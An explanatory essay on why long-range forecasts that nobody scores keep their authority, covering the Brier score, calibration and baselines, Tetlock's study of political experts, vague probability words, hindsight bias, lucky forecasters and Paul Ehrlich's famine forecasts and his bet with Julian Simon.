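# Why unscored long-range forecasts keep their social authority

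## What it takes to score a forecast

A long-range forecast is a statement about what will happen ten or more years ahead. *Superforecasting*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, gives the example of the polymath Herbert Simon, who in 1965 expected machines to be capable within twenty years of "any work a man can do". Banks pay famous commentators to describe the world economy of 2050 to wealthy clients, activists publish forecasts to stir people into action, and television hosts demand them for entertainment. Very few people later compare these forecasts with what happened. Tetlock, who has been scoring political experts since the 1980s, and Gardner mostly blame the buyers. They argue that hardly anyone collects evidence of accuracy because governments, businesses and the public do not ask for it.

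*Superforecasting* opens by comparing two forecasters. Thomas Friedman, the *New York Times* columnist, has millions of readers and talks to presidents about the Middle East and to billionaires at Davos, but nobody has rigorously tested his accuracy. Bill Flack, a retired US Department of Agriculture employee in Nebraska, has answered about three hundred questions in a forecasting tournament, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear device before the end of the year. Independent observers dated, recorded and checked every answer. Flack's record is excellent, but he isn't invited to Davos. The comparison is a little unfair to Friedman, since Flack's questions mostly ran over months and a columnist does more than forecast. Still, demand for a forecaster evidently need not match the evidence of their accuracy.

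People may still want forecasts even when everyone knows the forecasters' record is poor. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) retell a story about the economist Kenneth Arrow. As a young statistician in the Second World War, Arrow found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless and warned his superiors. The reply was that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

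### The parts of a scorable forecast

In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then the head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting "any significant market share". His forecast is hard to score because he gave no date and did not say which market he meant or how large a share would be significant. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, an article for managers, present the remark as a costly misjudgment, and most people would agree. According to Shortform's *Superforecasting Summary*, the iPhone took about 42% of the US smartphone market, which makes the forecast wrong, but about 6% of all mobile phones worldwide, which arguably makes it right.

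To be scored, a forecast must name an event, a date and a probability. It also needs resolution criteria, which are rules written in advance for deciding whether the event happened, and an agreed source of truth, such as a rain gauge or a statistical office. A forecast without a date can't be scored, even if it has everything else. Tetlock and Gardner, in a passage quoted in Econlib (2015), call forecasts without a time frame absurd and say that people make them routinely.

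Resolution criteria are hard to write. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues apply a "clairvoyance test", which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer the question without asking what it means, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked experts how likely various countries were to "officially declare" that they possessed nuclear weapons, and specified that at least one verifiable test explosion must back the declaration. Even that left room for argument, and the team rescored the answers under other readings of what had happened.

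The data used to check a forecast can also be inaccurate. According to the guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, meteorologists mostly ignore the errors in their instruments, which works as long as those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. Few measurements in politics are that accurate.

A forecast is unscored if nobody has systematically compared it with the outcome, whether or not anyone could. Friedman's columns are unscored, though a patient reader could probably extract some checkable claims from them. A forecast is unscorable if its wording, or the lack of a date or probability, leaves no agreed way to judge it, which is nearly true of Ballmer's remark.

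Some forecasts are scored badly. One mistake is to count only the hits, when a track record should include all of a forecaster's resolved forecasts. A person who makes a hundred forecasts, each with a one-in-ten chance of coming true, will get about ten right, which can look impressive if the misses are left out. Another mistake is to let forecasters grade themselves. Tetlock (2005), in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of his study of political experts, describes ideological camps that each insist on judging their own performance, including supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq who had an answer ready when the predicted weapons were not found. A third mistake is to report an accuracy figure with nothing to compare it to.

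### The Brier score, calibration and baselines

The usual score for a probability comes from Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau. In its simplest form the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counting as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance. If it happens, the gap is 0.1 and the forecast costs 0.01. If it does not, the gap is 0.9 and the cost is 0.81. Someone who says 50% about everything pays 0.25 every time. (Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his own figures are twice as large.)

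Why square the gap? Brier worried that forecasters would play the system, announcing whatever the scoring rewarded instead of what they believed. Squaring removes the temptation. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but announces *q*, the cost she should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Her announcement can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so her best policy is to say what she thinks. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper, and, as Kolassa explains in a tutorial on the score, they typically average the score over many forecasts. A single result is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, since things with a 10% chance do happen.

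The average combines several qualities, including calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the events a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% occur. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts this way. It rained 7% of the time when the forecaster had given less than a 20% chance, which fits those forecasts, but only half the time when the forecaster had given 80% or more. The forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones but gave probabilities that were far too high at the top of the scale. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being able to tell wetter days from drier ones. In a place where it rains on three days in ten, someone who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

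That constant 30% is useful as a baseline, a simple rule, such as "no change" or the past frequency, that a forecaster must beat to show skill. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Always saying 30% would have scored 0.21 (on the scale from 0 to 1), and the actual forecaster beat that with just under 0.10. Without a baseline, a figure can make a forecaster look more skilled than they are. The weather scientists' guide gives an invented year of yes-or-no rain forecasts in which 83% prove correct, but it stayed dry on 260 of the 365 days, so saying "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time.

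Baselines matter even more when events move slowly, because a forecast that nothing will change is usually right. A forecaster deserves little credit for judging Pakistan likelier than Iceland to acquire nuclear weapons, since, as Tetlock and colleagues point out, that didn't take a geopolitical genius.

### Tetlock's study of political experts

Tetlock applied these tools to experts in a study that ran from 1984 to 2004 and appeared in 2005 as the book *Expert Political Judgment*. The study involved 284 people whose professions included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and it had collected 82,361 forecasts by 2003 (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). The experts included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below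 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%, and the expert spread the probability across them (Collins, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*). Gardner and Tetlock put the total at about 28,000 predictions; the larger number probably counts each of the three outcomes separately. The experts answered questions both inside and outside their own fields, and most of the questions resolved within one, three or five years.

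Tetlock compared the experts' answers with several baselines. One gave each outcome an equal chance, and many later newspaper articles called it the "dart-throwing chimpanzee". On average, the experts barely beat it. They did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result later accounts rarely mention. But they did worse than a rule that extended recent trends, and much worse than formal statistical models. Specialists forecasting in their own fields did about as well as informed outsiders.

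They were also overconfident. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a 90% forecast scores 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. At a 70% hit rate that averages 0.25, the same as saying 50% about everything. With the same knowledge, the experts would have averaged 0.21 by saying 70%.

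The economist Bryan Caplan objected, in Bet On It's *Tackling Tetlock*, that Tetlock had chosen hard questions, which make experts look worse than a fair sample would. Collins notes that the format also helped the chimpanzee, because all three answer options were sensible and its random guesses could never include growth of a million per cent. Both points weaken the comparison with chance, but they do less to defend the experts in the comparison with the trend rule, because the rule faced the same questions.

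Tetlock found that some experts had modest foresight, which depended on how they thought rather than on their ideology or credentials. He borrowed the labels "fox" and "hedgehog" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who took them from a line of ancient Greek verse saying that the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explain events with a favourite theory, pile up reasons on one side, and readily call things certain or impossible. Foxes draw on many sources and often say "however". Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reproduces scores from the book on a scale where the average expert sits at zero and higher is better. Hedgehogs score −0.025, the chimpanzee −0.01, foxes 0.015 and a cautious trend rule 0.035. Part of the difference is how people respond to surprises. According to Collins, foxes revised their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory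 prescribed, and hedgehogs by 19%.

Hedgehogs err in opposite directions, so the average of many hedgehogs' forecasts is about as accurate as the average of many foxes' forecasts. Tschoegl and Armstrong think this gives buyers a sensible reason to keep consulting hedgehogs. When Tschoegl was a bank economist in Tokyo, his clients, who managed investment funds, listened to several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one.

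The study's most relevant finding about authority is that better-known experts tended to be less accurate, though the effect is small. Tetlock wrote in a newspaper column that hedgehogs make more mistakes, "but they pile up more hits on Google". *Expert political judgment* (Tetlock, 2006) reports that thinkers who weighed both sides were less prominent, with a correlation of 0.28, which means that thinking style accounts for about 8% of the variation in prominence. Overcoming Bias describes the direct link between fame and error as mild and not statistically significant. The direction of causation is also unclear, since overconfident experts may be more quotable and may also seek more attention. The data are better evidence that fame is no sign of accuracy than that it is a sign of error.

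Tetlock has spent years correcting the popular version of this research. He and Gardner insist that the average expert did little better than guessing on many of the questions, but not all. Experts beat chance most easily one year out and came close to chance at three to five years. Tetlock and colleagues add that the study never showed experts to be no better than chance, and that it had no data bearing directly on whether forecasting beyond three or five years is futile. Questions about 10 and 25 years ahead were a small side exercise. The 25-year forecasts could not be fully scored until 2022, and the results were mixed.

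Tetlock's newspaper column quotes some ten-year forecasts. Optimists gave an average probability of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. Those results are dreadful, but they come from the boldest forecasters at either end and are little evidence about experts in general. Michael Gove, a leading campaigner for Britain's exit from the European Union, still brought up the book as a reason to doubt the experts on the other side.

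### Authority without a record

Social authority is a source's power to move beliefs, money or policy, whether or not the source deserves it. Signs of it can include citations, search results, speaking fees, invitations to studios and conferences, and plans and laws that rely on a forecast. But people also cite forecasts to mock them, and a client may pay for an entertaining dinner speaker. Even use in policy does not prove trust, since the general in Arrow's story used forecasts he did not believe.

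There are several possible explanations for why forecasters keep their authority when their record is missing or bad. They may word their claims so that no outcome could count against them. Audiences may remember the hits and forget or excuse the misses. People may trust a forecast because it comes from a university, a bank or an agency, without checking its record. They may also want something other than accuracy, such as comfort or a reason to act. A contrasting view is that forecasters have earned some of the trust, and that proper scoring would show this.

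## Wording that cannot be proved wrong

The simplest explanation is that forecasters stay respected because their forecasts can't be proved wrong. In a class published by the online magazine Edge (2015), Tetlock said high-status pundits have mastered "appearing to go out on a limb" without actually doing so. They vividly describe a very good or very bad outcome but leave out the conditions, the date and the likelihood. If this is right, pundits don't need a forgetful or forgiving audience, because even a reader who checked twenty years of their columns would find nothing to mark wrong.

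### Undefined terms

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten or more years have been. He was working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to rely on such forecasts. He looked for systematic studies and commissioned a new one, but learned little from any of them, for seven reasons:

1. Many forecasts are too imprecise to judge.
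2. Even when a forecast is precise, the data needed to check it may be missing, private or unreliable.
3. Forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence.
4. There is usually no baseline, so nobody can tell whether the forecasts were hard or easy.
5. The forecasters' incentives to be accurate were weak or unclear.
6. Few studies can show why some forecasts did better than others.
7. Past exercises may differ too much from the forecasts a grantmaker needs.

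Clearer wording would fix imprecision and missing probabilities, but the other obstacles would remain. A 1980 forecast that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000 is fairly precise, yet the researchers who checked it had to guess because neither of their two sources gave figures for 2000 itself. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent forecasting exercises ever checked the results.

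A 1964 forecast said that "a central data storage facility with wide access" for retrieving information would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that, even with these dates, the forecast could be true of different decades depending on what "wide access" means. If thousands of users are enough, the early computer networks of the 1970s qualify, and the forecast came true near the start of its period. If it takes millions, it came true around 1990, just before the period ended. If it takes billions, it came true around 2010, about twenty years late. A strict judge could also say that it still hasn't come true, because the internet has no central store. People who agree on all the facts could therefore disagree about whether the forecast was right.

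Other forecasts from 1964 included "reliable weather forecasts" and, by 2000, "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". The second phrase leaves unclear whether a chess program would count, or a machine that passed IQ tests but could do nothing else.

Forecasters of that period could be precise when they had something to measure. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000 (it was about 370), and a 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion (it was about 6.1 billion). Most of the precise forecasts in Muehlhauser's review concern quantities that people already measured, while many of the vague ones concern inventions that did not exist yet. Much of the vagueness was therefore probably honest, but that does not make the forecasts any easier to prove wrong.

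The people who check forecasts can also add confusion. The study that Open Philanthropy commissioned treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the study marked the forecast wrong by thirteen years.

### Open dates and missing conditions

A forecast without a date can come true but can't be proved wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that two hostile countries go to war. Someone who says only that war "is coming" has a 40% chance of being right within ten years and a 92% chance within fifty, without knowing anything about either country. If war still hasn't started by then, the forecast isn't wrong, because it could still come true. A forecaster can avoid being proved wrong in a similar way by giving a date and moving it back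 whenever it comes close.

Vague dates also leave room for argument. In the 1960s, Wark surveyed 240 American intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers about the imprecise expressions in intelligence reports for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. 34% took "next few years" to mean two to five years, 30% two to four, and 19% two to three. A phrase such as "in the coming decades" presumably allows a far wider range of interpretations.

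Attaching a condition can also protect a forecast from being proved wrong. If a forecaster warns of disaster "unless governments act" and no disaster comes, the forecaster can say that governments acted. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, says that when customers demanded an estimate nobody could make, his colleagues sometimes wrote that things would probably continue "but only if" several conditions held, without saying how likely those conditions were. They could not decline, because the customers would ask, "what are you paid for, anyway?" Kent saw the ifs as an attempt to stay honest, and a stated condition does at least tell the reader what to watch. A forecaster who leaves the condition out can still invent one afterwards.

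### What readers take "likely" to mean

Kent's interest in wording began with a misunderstanding. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate said that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the other board members who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

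No attack came. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the member whose estimate was 20% would have scored 0.04 and the member whose estimate was 80% would have scored 0.64. But the published forecast was "a serious possibility", which gave no number to score, so nobody on the board could be proved wrong.

Kent and a colleague drew up a table to fix the meanings of words that express probability. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, give or take 5 to 12 points. Writers were to use "possible" only when they could not give odds, and never to put a word like "serious" in front of it. Some people liked the table, and a good many laughed at it. Opponents whom Kent called "poets" said he was giving language a bogus precision, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. He also suspected that writers, himself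 included, respond to a difficult estimate by looking for an expression that seems definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility".

Wark's survey suggests that the problem is worse for some words than for others. For each of six expressions, the table gives the analysts' most common reading and the share of analysts whose reading was within ten points of it.

| Expression | Most common reading | Analysts within ten points |
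|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Could | 50% | 60% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Analysts who worked with these words every day understood "probably" in much the same way, but other groups are less consistent. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (Ebert, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who use Scottish avalanche forecasts and the professionals who write them. Both groups varied widely in the probabilities they attached to the scale's danger levels, and the users' figures for "likely" depended on whether the question asked for a percentage or a frequency. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a survey of 1,700 people by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin, in which most readings of "real possibility" fell between about 20% and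 80%, the same spread that Kent had found on his board.

Official definitions help only if readers can't avoid them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities each one meant. They measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, if the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20% and a reader says 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. With words alone, the average overlap was 32%. Printing the official range in brackets after the words raised it to 66%, but a link to a table of definitions or a pop-up made little difference.

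These misunderstandings can have serious consequences. Open Philanthropy's review repeats a story from *Superforecasting* about the American plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance". The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against, but Kennedy thought they meant much better odds.

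The word "could" is even safer for the forecaster. In a video for Big Think, Tetlock says that an asteroid could vaporize us all in the next 24 hours and that the sun could rise tomorrow, and both statements are correct. A pundit who says that an event could happen can point to the forecast if it does, and hasn't been proved wrong if it doesn't.

Numerical forecasts, by contrast, attract blame even when they are reasonable. A prediction market once gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down President Obama's health care law. The court upheld it, and the *New York Times* journalist David Leonhardt called the forecast wrong. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts*, an excerpt from *Superforecasting*, objects that the market had also given the law a 25% chance of surviving. A pundit who had written that the court "may well" strike the law down could have defended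 that forecast more easily.

### Credibility after an unlikely event

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (2018), Jenkins, Harris and Lark found that when an unlikely event happened, people forgave an expert more easily for having said "20%" than for having said "unlikely". This is the opposite of what we would expect if vague words protected forecasters. In their first experiment, 291 people read about an erupting volcano. An expert said that lava was "unlikely" to flow 3.5 km, or that there was a "20% likelihood" of it, or gave both the word and the number, in either order. The participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the expert seemed on a five-point scale, then rated the expert again after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km.

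The expert lost credibility in every version, most after saying only "unlikely" and least after saying only "20% likelihood". The format explained roughly 8% of the variation in the losses. The expert lost significantly more credibility when the number appeared in brackets after the word than when it appeared alone.

A second experiment, with 243 people and scenarios about a flood or a forest fire, gave the same result for "unlikely" and found no difference between "20%" and "10–30%". A third, with 246 people, used only numbers and compared "20%" with a wide and a narrow range. The expert's credibility fell by about the same amount with all three formats. Before people knew the outcome, the format had no robust effect on credibility in any of the experiments. It also had no consistent effect on whether people said they would take actions such as evacuating a city or paying for insurance.

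The reason probably has more to do with emphasis than precision. Jenkins and Harris (2020), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, argue that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so it looks especially wrong when the event happens. "A small chance" can describe the same odds while drawing attention to the event. According to Dhami and Mandel's 2022 review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, experts who said "small chance" lost less credibility after an unexpected event than those who said "doubtful". When the event doesn't happen, the negative wording does better.

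Vague odds probably protect a forecaster best when the date is vague too. If the forecast has a fixed date, the forecaster must choose the wording without knowing which outcome it will have to fit. A pundit who says that a crash "could" come, without giving a deadline, will look right if one comes and can't be proved wrong before then.

The experiments did not test this combination. Participants met an invented expert once, judged a forecast about a precise distance, and learned the outcome within minutes. Those conditions are very different from twenty years of newspaper columns, and they leave out most of the devices that pundits use.

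### Predictions that fit almost anything

In the late 1940s the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them a sketch of their character. The students believed the sketches were personal, but all were identical, and Forer had taken most of the lines from an astrology book. Each sketch included the claims that the student wanted to be liked and was sometimes unsure of having made the right decision. On average, the students rated the sketch's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. The tendency to accept a description that fits nearly everyone as an insight about oneself is called the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect after the showman P. T. Barnum.

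Readers can make the same mistake with some forecasts. "Growing instability in the Middle East over the next decade" would have fit almost any decade since the Second World War. Forer's students could each recall a decision they had doubted, but didn't ask how many other people could too. Similarly, a reader of the forecast can think of a particular coup or war without asking how many other decades the forecast would fit. Open Philanthropy quotes Tetlock as saying there is no evidence that political or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years ahead, apart from "the excruciatingly obvious" (such as that there will be conflicts) and the odd lucky hit.

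The comparison is imperfect because Forer's students were reading about themselves, in a text they thought a psychologist had written for them, while a forecast about the world economy isn't personal. Later research also found that people accept flattering sketches more readily than unflattering ones, and such forecasts are often gloomy. The effect probably applies best to advice that seems tailor-made, such as a consultant telling a company that its industry faces disruption. It also does more to explain why a broad forecast looks accurate afterwards than why anyone believed it beforehand.

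### The case for vague forecasts

Some expectations are themselves imprecise, and making them precise can change their meaning. If the forecasters of 1964 had written that a million people would have accounts at one central computer by 1991, a judge would have marked the forecast false, although they had foreseen something like the internet. Muehlhauser admits that most of Open Philanthropy's own forecasts about its grants are imprecise, because the things that matter most to a grant are often impossible to define exactly or would take far too much work to define.

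Ebert and colleagues explain that avalanche forecasters are wary of numerical probabilities because a danger level covers a whole region whose slopes differ widely, the risk depends partly on what the skier does, and it could be irresponsible to treat a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche as "unlikely". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* adds that people's intuitive probability estimates are badly calibrated and overconfident. This is a good reason to distrust the numbers, but replacing them with words doesn't help, because a forecaster who writes "very likely" instead of 90% is just as overconfident and nobody can detect it. Dhami and Mandel recommend precise numbers for decisions that matter, and numerical ranges where a single figure would misrepresent what is known.

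Forecasters can also keep the vague wording and name a judge in advance. Open Philanthropy gives an example from the forecasting site Metaculus, which asked whether two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that their low-energy nuclear technology worked. Two named people would decide, and if they disagreed, a panel of three physicists would vote. This makes almost any forecast scorable, but it takes a lot of effort, and the forecaster has to predict how the judges will rule as well as whether the technology will work. A thirty-year forecast also needs judges who will still be alive to rule on it.

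A vague forecast can be sincere and even useful, but it can't add to a track record, so it gives readers no reason to trust the forecaster's next one.

### Precise forecasts that failed

Vagueness does not seem to be the whole explanation, since it would make the most careful hedgers the most famous, and Tetlock's better-known experts tended to be the bolder hedgehogs. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the media flock to pundits who project confidence and can build a powerful narrative on it. Some of that boldness may be only apparent, as he says of pundits in general, but the hedgehogs in his study were overconfident even on precise questions.

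Some well-known people have also made clear, dated forecasts, got them wrong and kept their standing. The biologist Paul Ehrlich kept his after wrongly forecasting mass famine. Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell wrote in 1958 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Anyone could check that forecast in 1968, when computers were nowhere near the title, and no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Critics of AI had been quoting the forecast against Simon and Newell since the 1960s, but it did their reputations little harm. The two won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 1975, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. They won these prizes for their research, so the prizes don't show that people still trusted their forecasts.

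## How hits are remembered and misses excused

A forecaster can make a clear prediction, get it wrong and still keep a good reputation if nobody remembers the prediction accurately. Checking old forecasts takes effort, and people usually have little reason to do it. Forecasters tend to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were, and they have explanations for the misses they do remember. Audiences often first hear of a forecaster because of a success. None of this depends on vague wording or dishonesty, so it could also explain why precise forecasts keep their authority.

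### Hindsight bias

In 1972 President Nixon visited China and then the Soviet Union. Before the trips, Fischhoff and Beyth (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974) asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each visit, such as Nixon meeting Mao Zedong at least once, or the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space programme. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their original answers or, if they had forgotten one, to give the answer they would have given at the time. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

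The results, published in a 1975 journal article, cover 116 students. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it. The share was 67% when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart. The evidence was weaker for events that had not happened. Only 57% of students mostly remembered giving those lower probabilities than they had, and in one class most students erred the other way. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may barely notice when something fails to happen.

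The distortion could be large. If a student had given an event a 20% chance and later believed it had happened, the line the researchers fitted to the answers puts the remembered chance at about 61%. That figure is imprecise because some points on the line rest on five answers or fewer. But the students did forget most of their surprises. They believed that 10% of the events they had called impossible had happened, yet they remembered giving hardly any of the events that happened less than a 30% chance.

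Misremembering a forecast makes it hard to learn from mistakes. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine someone who gave an event a 30% chance, was unprepared when it happened, and now remembers having said 50%. They may resolve to prepare for 50% events in future, and will be unprepared again when the next 30% event happens. An accurate memory would have taught them that their information was poor and that they should expect more surprises.

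Only about half of the original students attended the second session, and the researchers had to reach others by post, but similar distortions turned up elsewhere. Blank et al. describe a 1977 study by Fischhoff in which people who learned facts, such as that the story of Aladdin came from Persia, then remembered being more confident of the right answer than they had been.

Hindsight bias explains why forecasters stay confident better than it explains why audiences keep trusting them. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no predictions what probabilities they would have given before the trips. For most of the events they believed had happened, about two-thirds of these students gave higher probabilities than the other students had typically given in advance. A reader with the same bias will think a financial crash was obvious all along, and should therefore think less of an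 expert who missed it. The bias would protect the expert only if readers also misremembered what the expert had said, which the study did not test.

### Excuses for failed forecasts

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock catalogued how experts defended their failed forecasts. Some said the event had nearly happened, or that they were wrong only about the timing. Others said the conditions for their forecast had not been met, or that they had made the right mistake because the opposite error would have been worse. An expert who believes such an excuse has little reason to change their mind, which may be part of why the hedgehogs in Tetlock's study revised their beliefs so little after surprises.

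Excuses for failed forecasts are sometimes legitimate. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance to something that nearly happened may have judged the situation well. But that forecaster already allowed a 30% chance that it wouldn't happen. Forecasters who said the event was certain need the excuse most. If they use it, they should also discount their successes that nearly didn't happen, which people rarely volunteer to do.

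One way to treat near misses fairly is to rescore everybody's forecasts as though the near miss had happened. Tetlock and colleagues did this with their 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons. They asked colleagues which countries might plausibly have become declared nuclear powers but did not, and only Iran seemed at least moderately plausible. The specialists' lead over other forecasters would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb, but disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Because the result depends so much on which near miss is chosen, the forecaster making the excuse shouldn't choose it.

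The timing excuse is reasonable when the event happens soon after the deadline and for the reasons the forecaster gave. Someone who in 1980 expected a government to fall by 1990, and saw it fall in 1991, understood something that a person who expected it to last forever did not. If the event still hasn't happened, "not yet" is a new forecast and needs a new date. An unmet condition is a good excuse only if the forecaster wrote the condition down beforehand and other people can check it. Even then, the forecast is void and doesn't count as a hit.

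People who use the "right mistake" defence confuse a forecast with a decision. Suppose evacuating a town costs $5 million and a flood would do $100 million of harm if everyone stayed. Evacuation is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 5%. An official who evacuates the town each time the chance reaches 10% will usually see no flood, and is still making a good decision. But the forecaster should report the chance as 10%. Someone who says 90% to make sure people leave has made a bad forecast, even if leaving was wise. Tetlock and colleagues say this kind of shading is quite common, though the Brier score discourages it.

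A forecaster can make misses harder to excuse by reviewing old predictions in public, as an analyst at the research company Gartner has done. Others can then at least challenge the excuses.

### Lucky forecasters

If 1,000 people guess the outcomes of five even-odds events by tossing coins, each has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so about 31 of them will. If journalists interview only those 31, the public will see only perfect records, even though each of the 31 has just a 50% chance of being right about the next event. Even with ten events, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the thousand gets them all right. To judge the winners, a reader would need to know how many people were guessing, which is hard to learn when the losers are rarely interviewed.

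The same problem affects stories about success in general. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* mentions a 2018 *New York Times* article on the morning habits of 300 "high achievers". Readers can't tell from such an article whether early rising helps, because they don't learn when low achievers get up.

A correct forecast of an extreme outcome can be a sign of bad judgement. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the available information will seldom predict one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that the people who do predict them are more likely to overreact to a single signal or trust their gut.

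In an invented example, 90 out of 100 forecasters are careful and 10 are reckless. The reckless ones each predict a crash in 30% of years, whatever the evidence. When a crash is coming, only 2% of the careful ones predict it. In a crash year, then, about two careful forecasters and three reckless ones are right. The reckless forecasters make up a tenth of the profession but more than 60% of the people who can say they saw the crash coming. They also predict a crash in 30% of the quiet years.

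Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* reports on survey data covering three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. The forecasters who had become famous for going against the consensus were the worst over the long term. One of them, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most forecasters expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a Californian manufacturer who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two preceding periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Fang warns that people who misunderstand this may end up giving forecaster-of-the-year awards to "a procession of cranks".

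A bold forecaster may still be skilled. In the invented example, a correct call from someone who had seldom predicted a crash before would be good evidence of skill. But the audience needs to see the earlier forecasts to distinguish that person from someone who predicts crashes often. People can look up past quarterly inflation forecasts, but someone who forecasts thirty years ahead may have only one or two resolved forecasts in a lifetime. If one of those is a spectacular hit, the audience has at most one other to judge by.

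### Paul Ehrlich

Selection by outcome explains how people become famous for hits, but not how Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, stayed famous after a miss. In a 1967 article quoted in Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), he wrote, "Sometime between 1970 and 1985, the world will undergo vast famines." He said hundreds of millions of people would starve to death. *The Population Bomb*, which he wrote with his wife Anne, followed in 1968 and sold 3 million copies. Famines in those years, including in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, killed far fewer people than he predicted.

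In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would overcome shortages, made a bet with Ehrlich about the prices of raw materials. With the help of two colleagues, Ehrlich chose chrome, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Ehrlich would win if the inflation-adjusted price of the basket had risen by 1990, and Simon would win if it had fallen. Simon won easily, as all five metals became cheaper even before allowing for inflation.

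The bet became a standard anecdote in environmental economics textbooks, and opponents of environmental regulation often cite it as proof that scarcity is no great worry. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, tested how much the outcome depended on the starting year. They used metal prices from 1900 to 2008, assumed an equal sum spent on each metal, and repeated the bet for every ten-year period. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8%. The decade of the actual bet, which began in 1980, was among his fifteen worst, and the decade from 1998 would have been his best.

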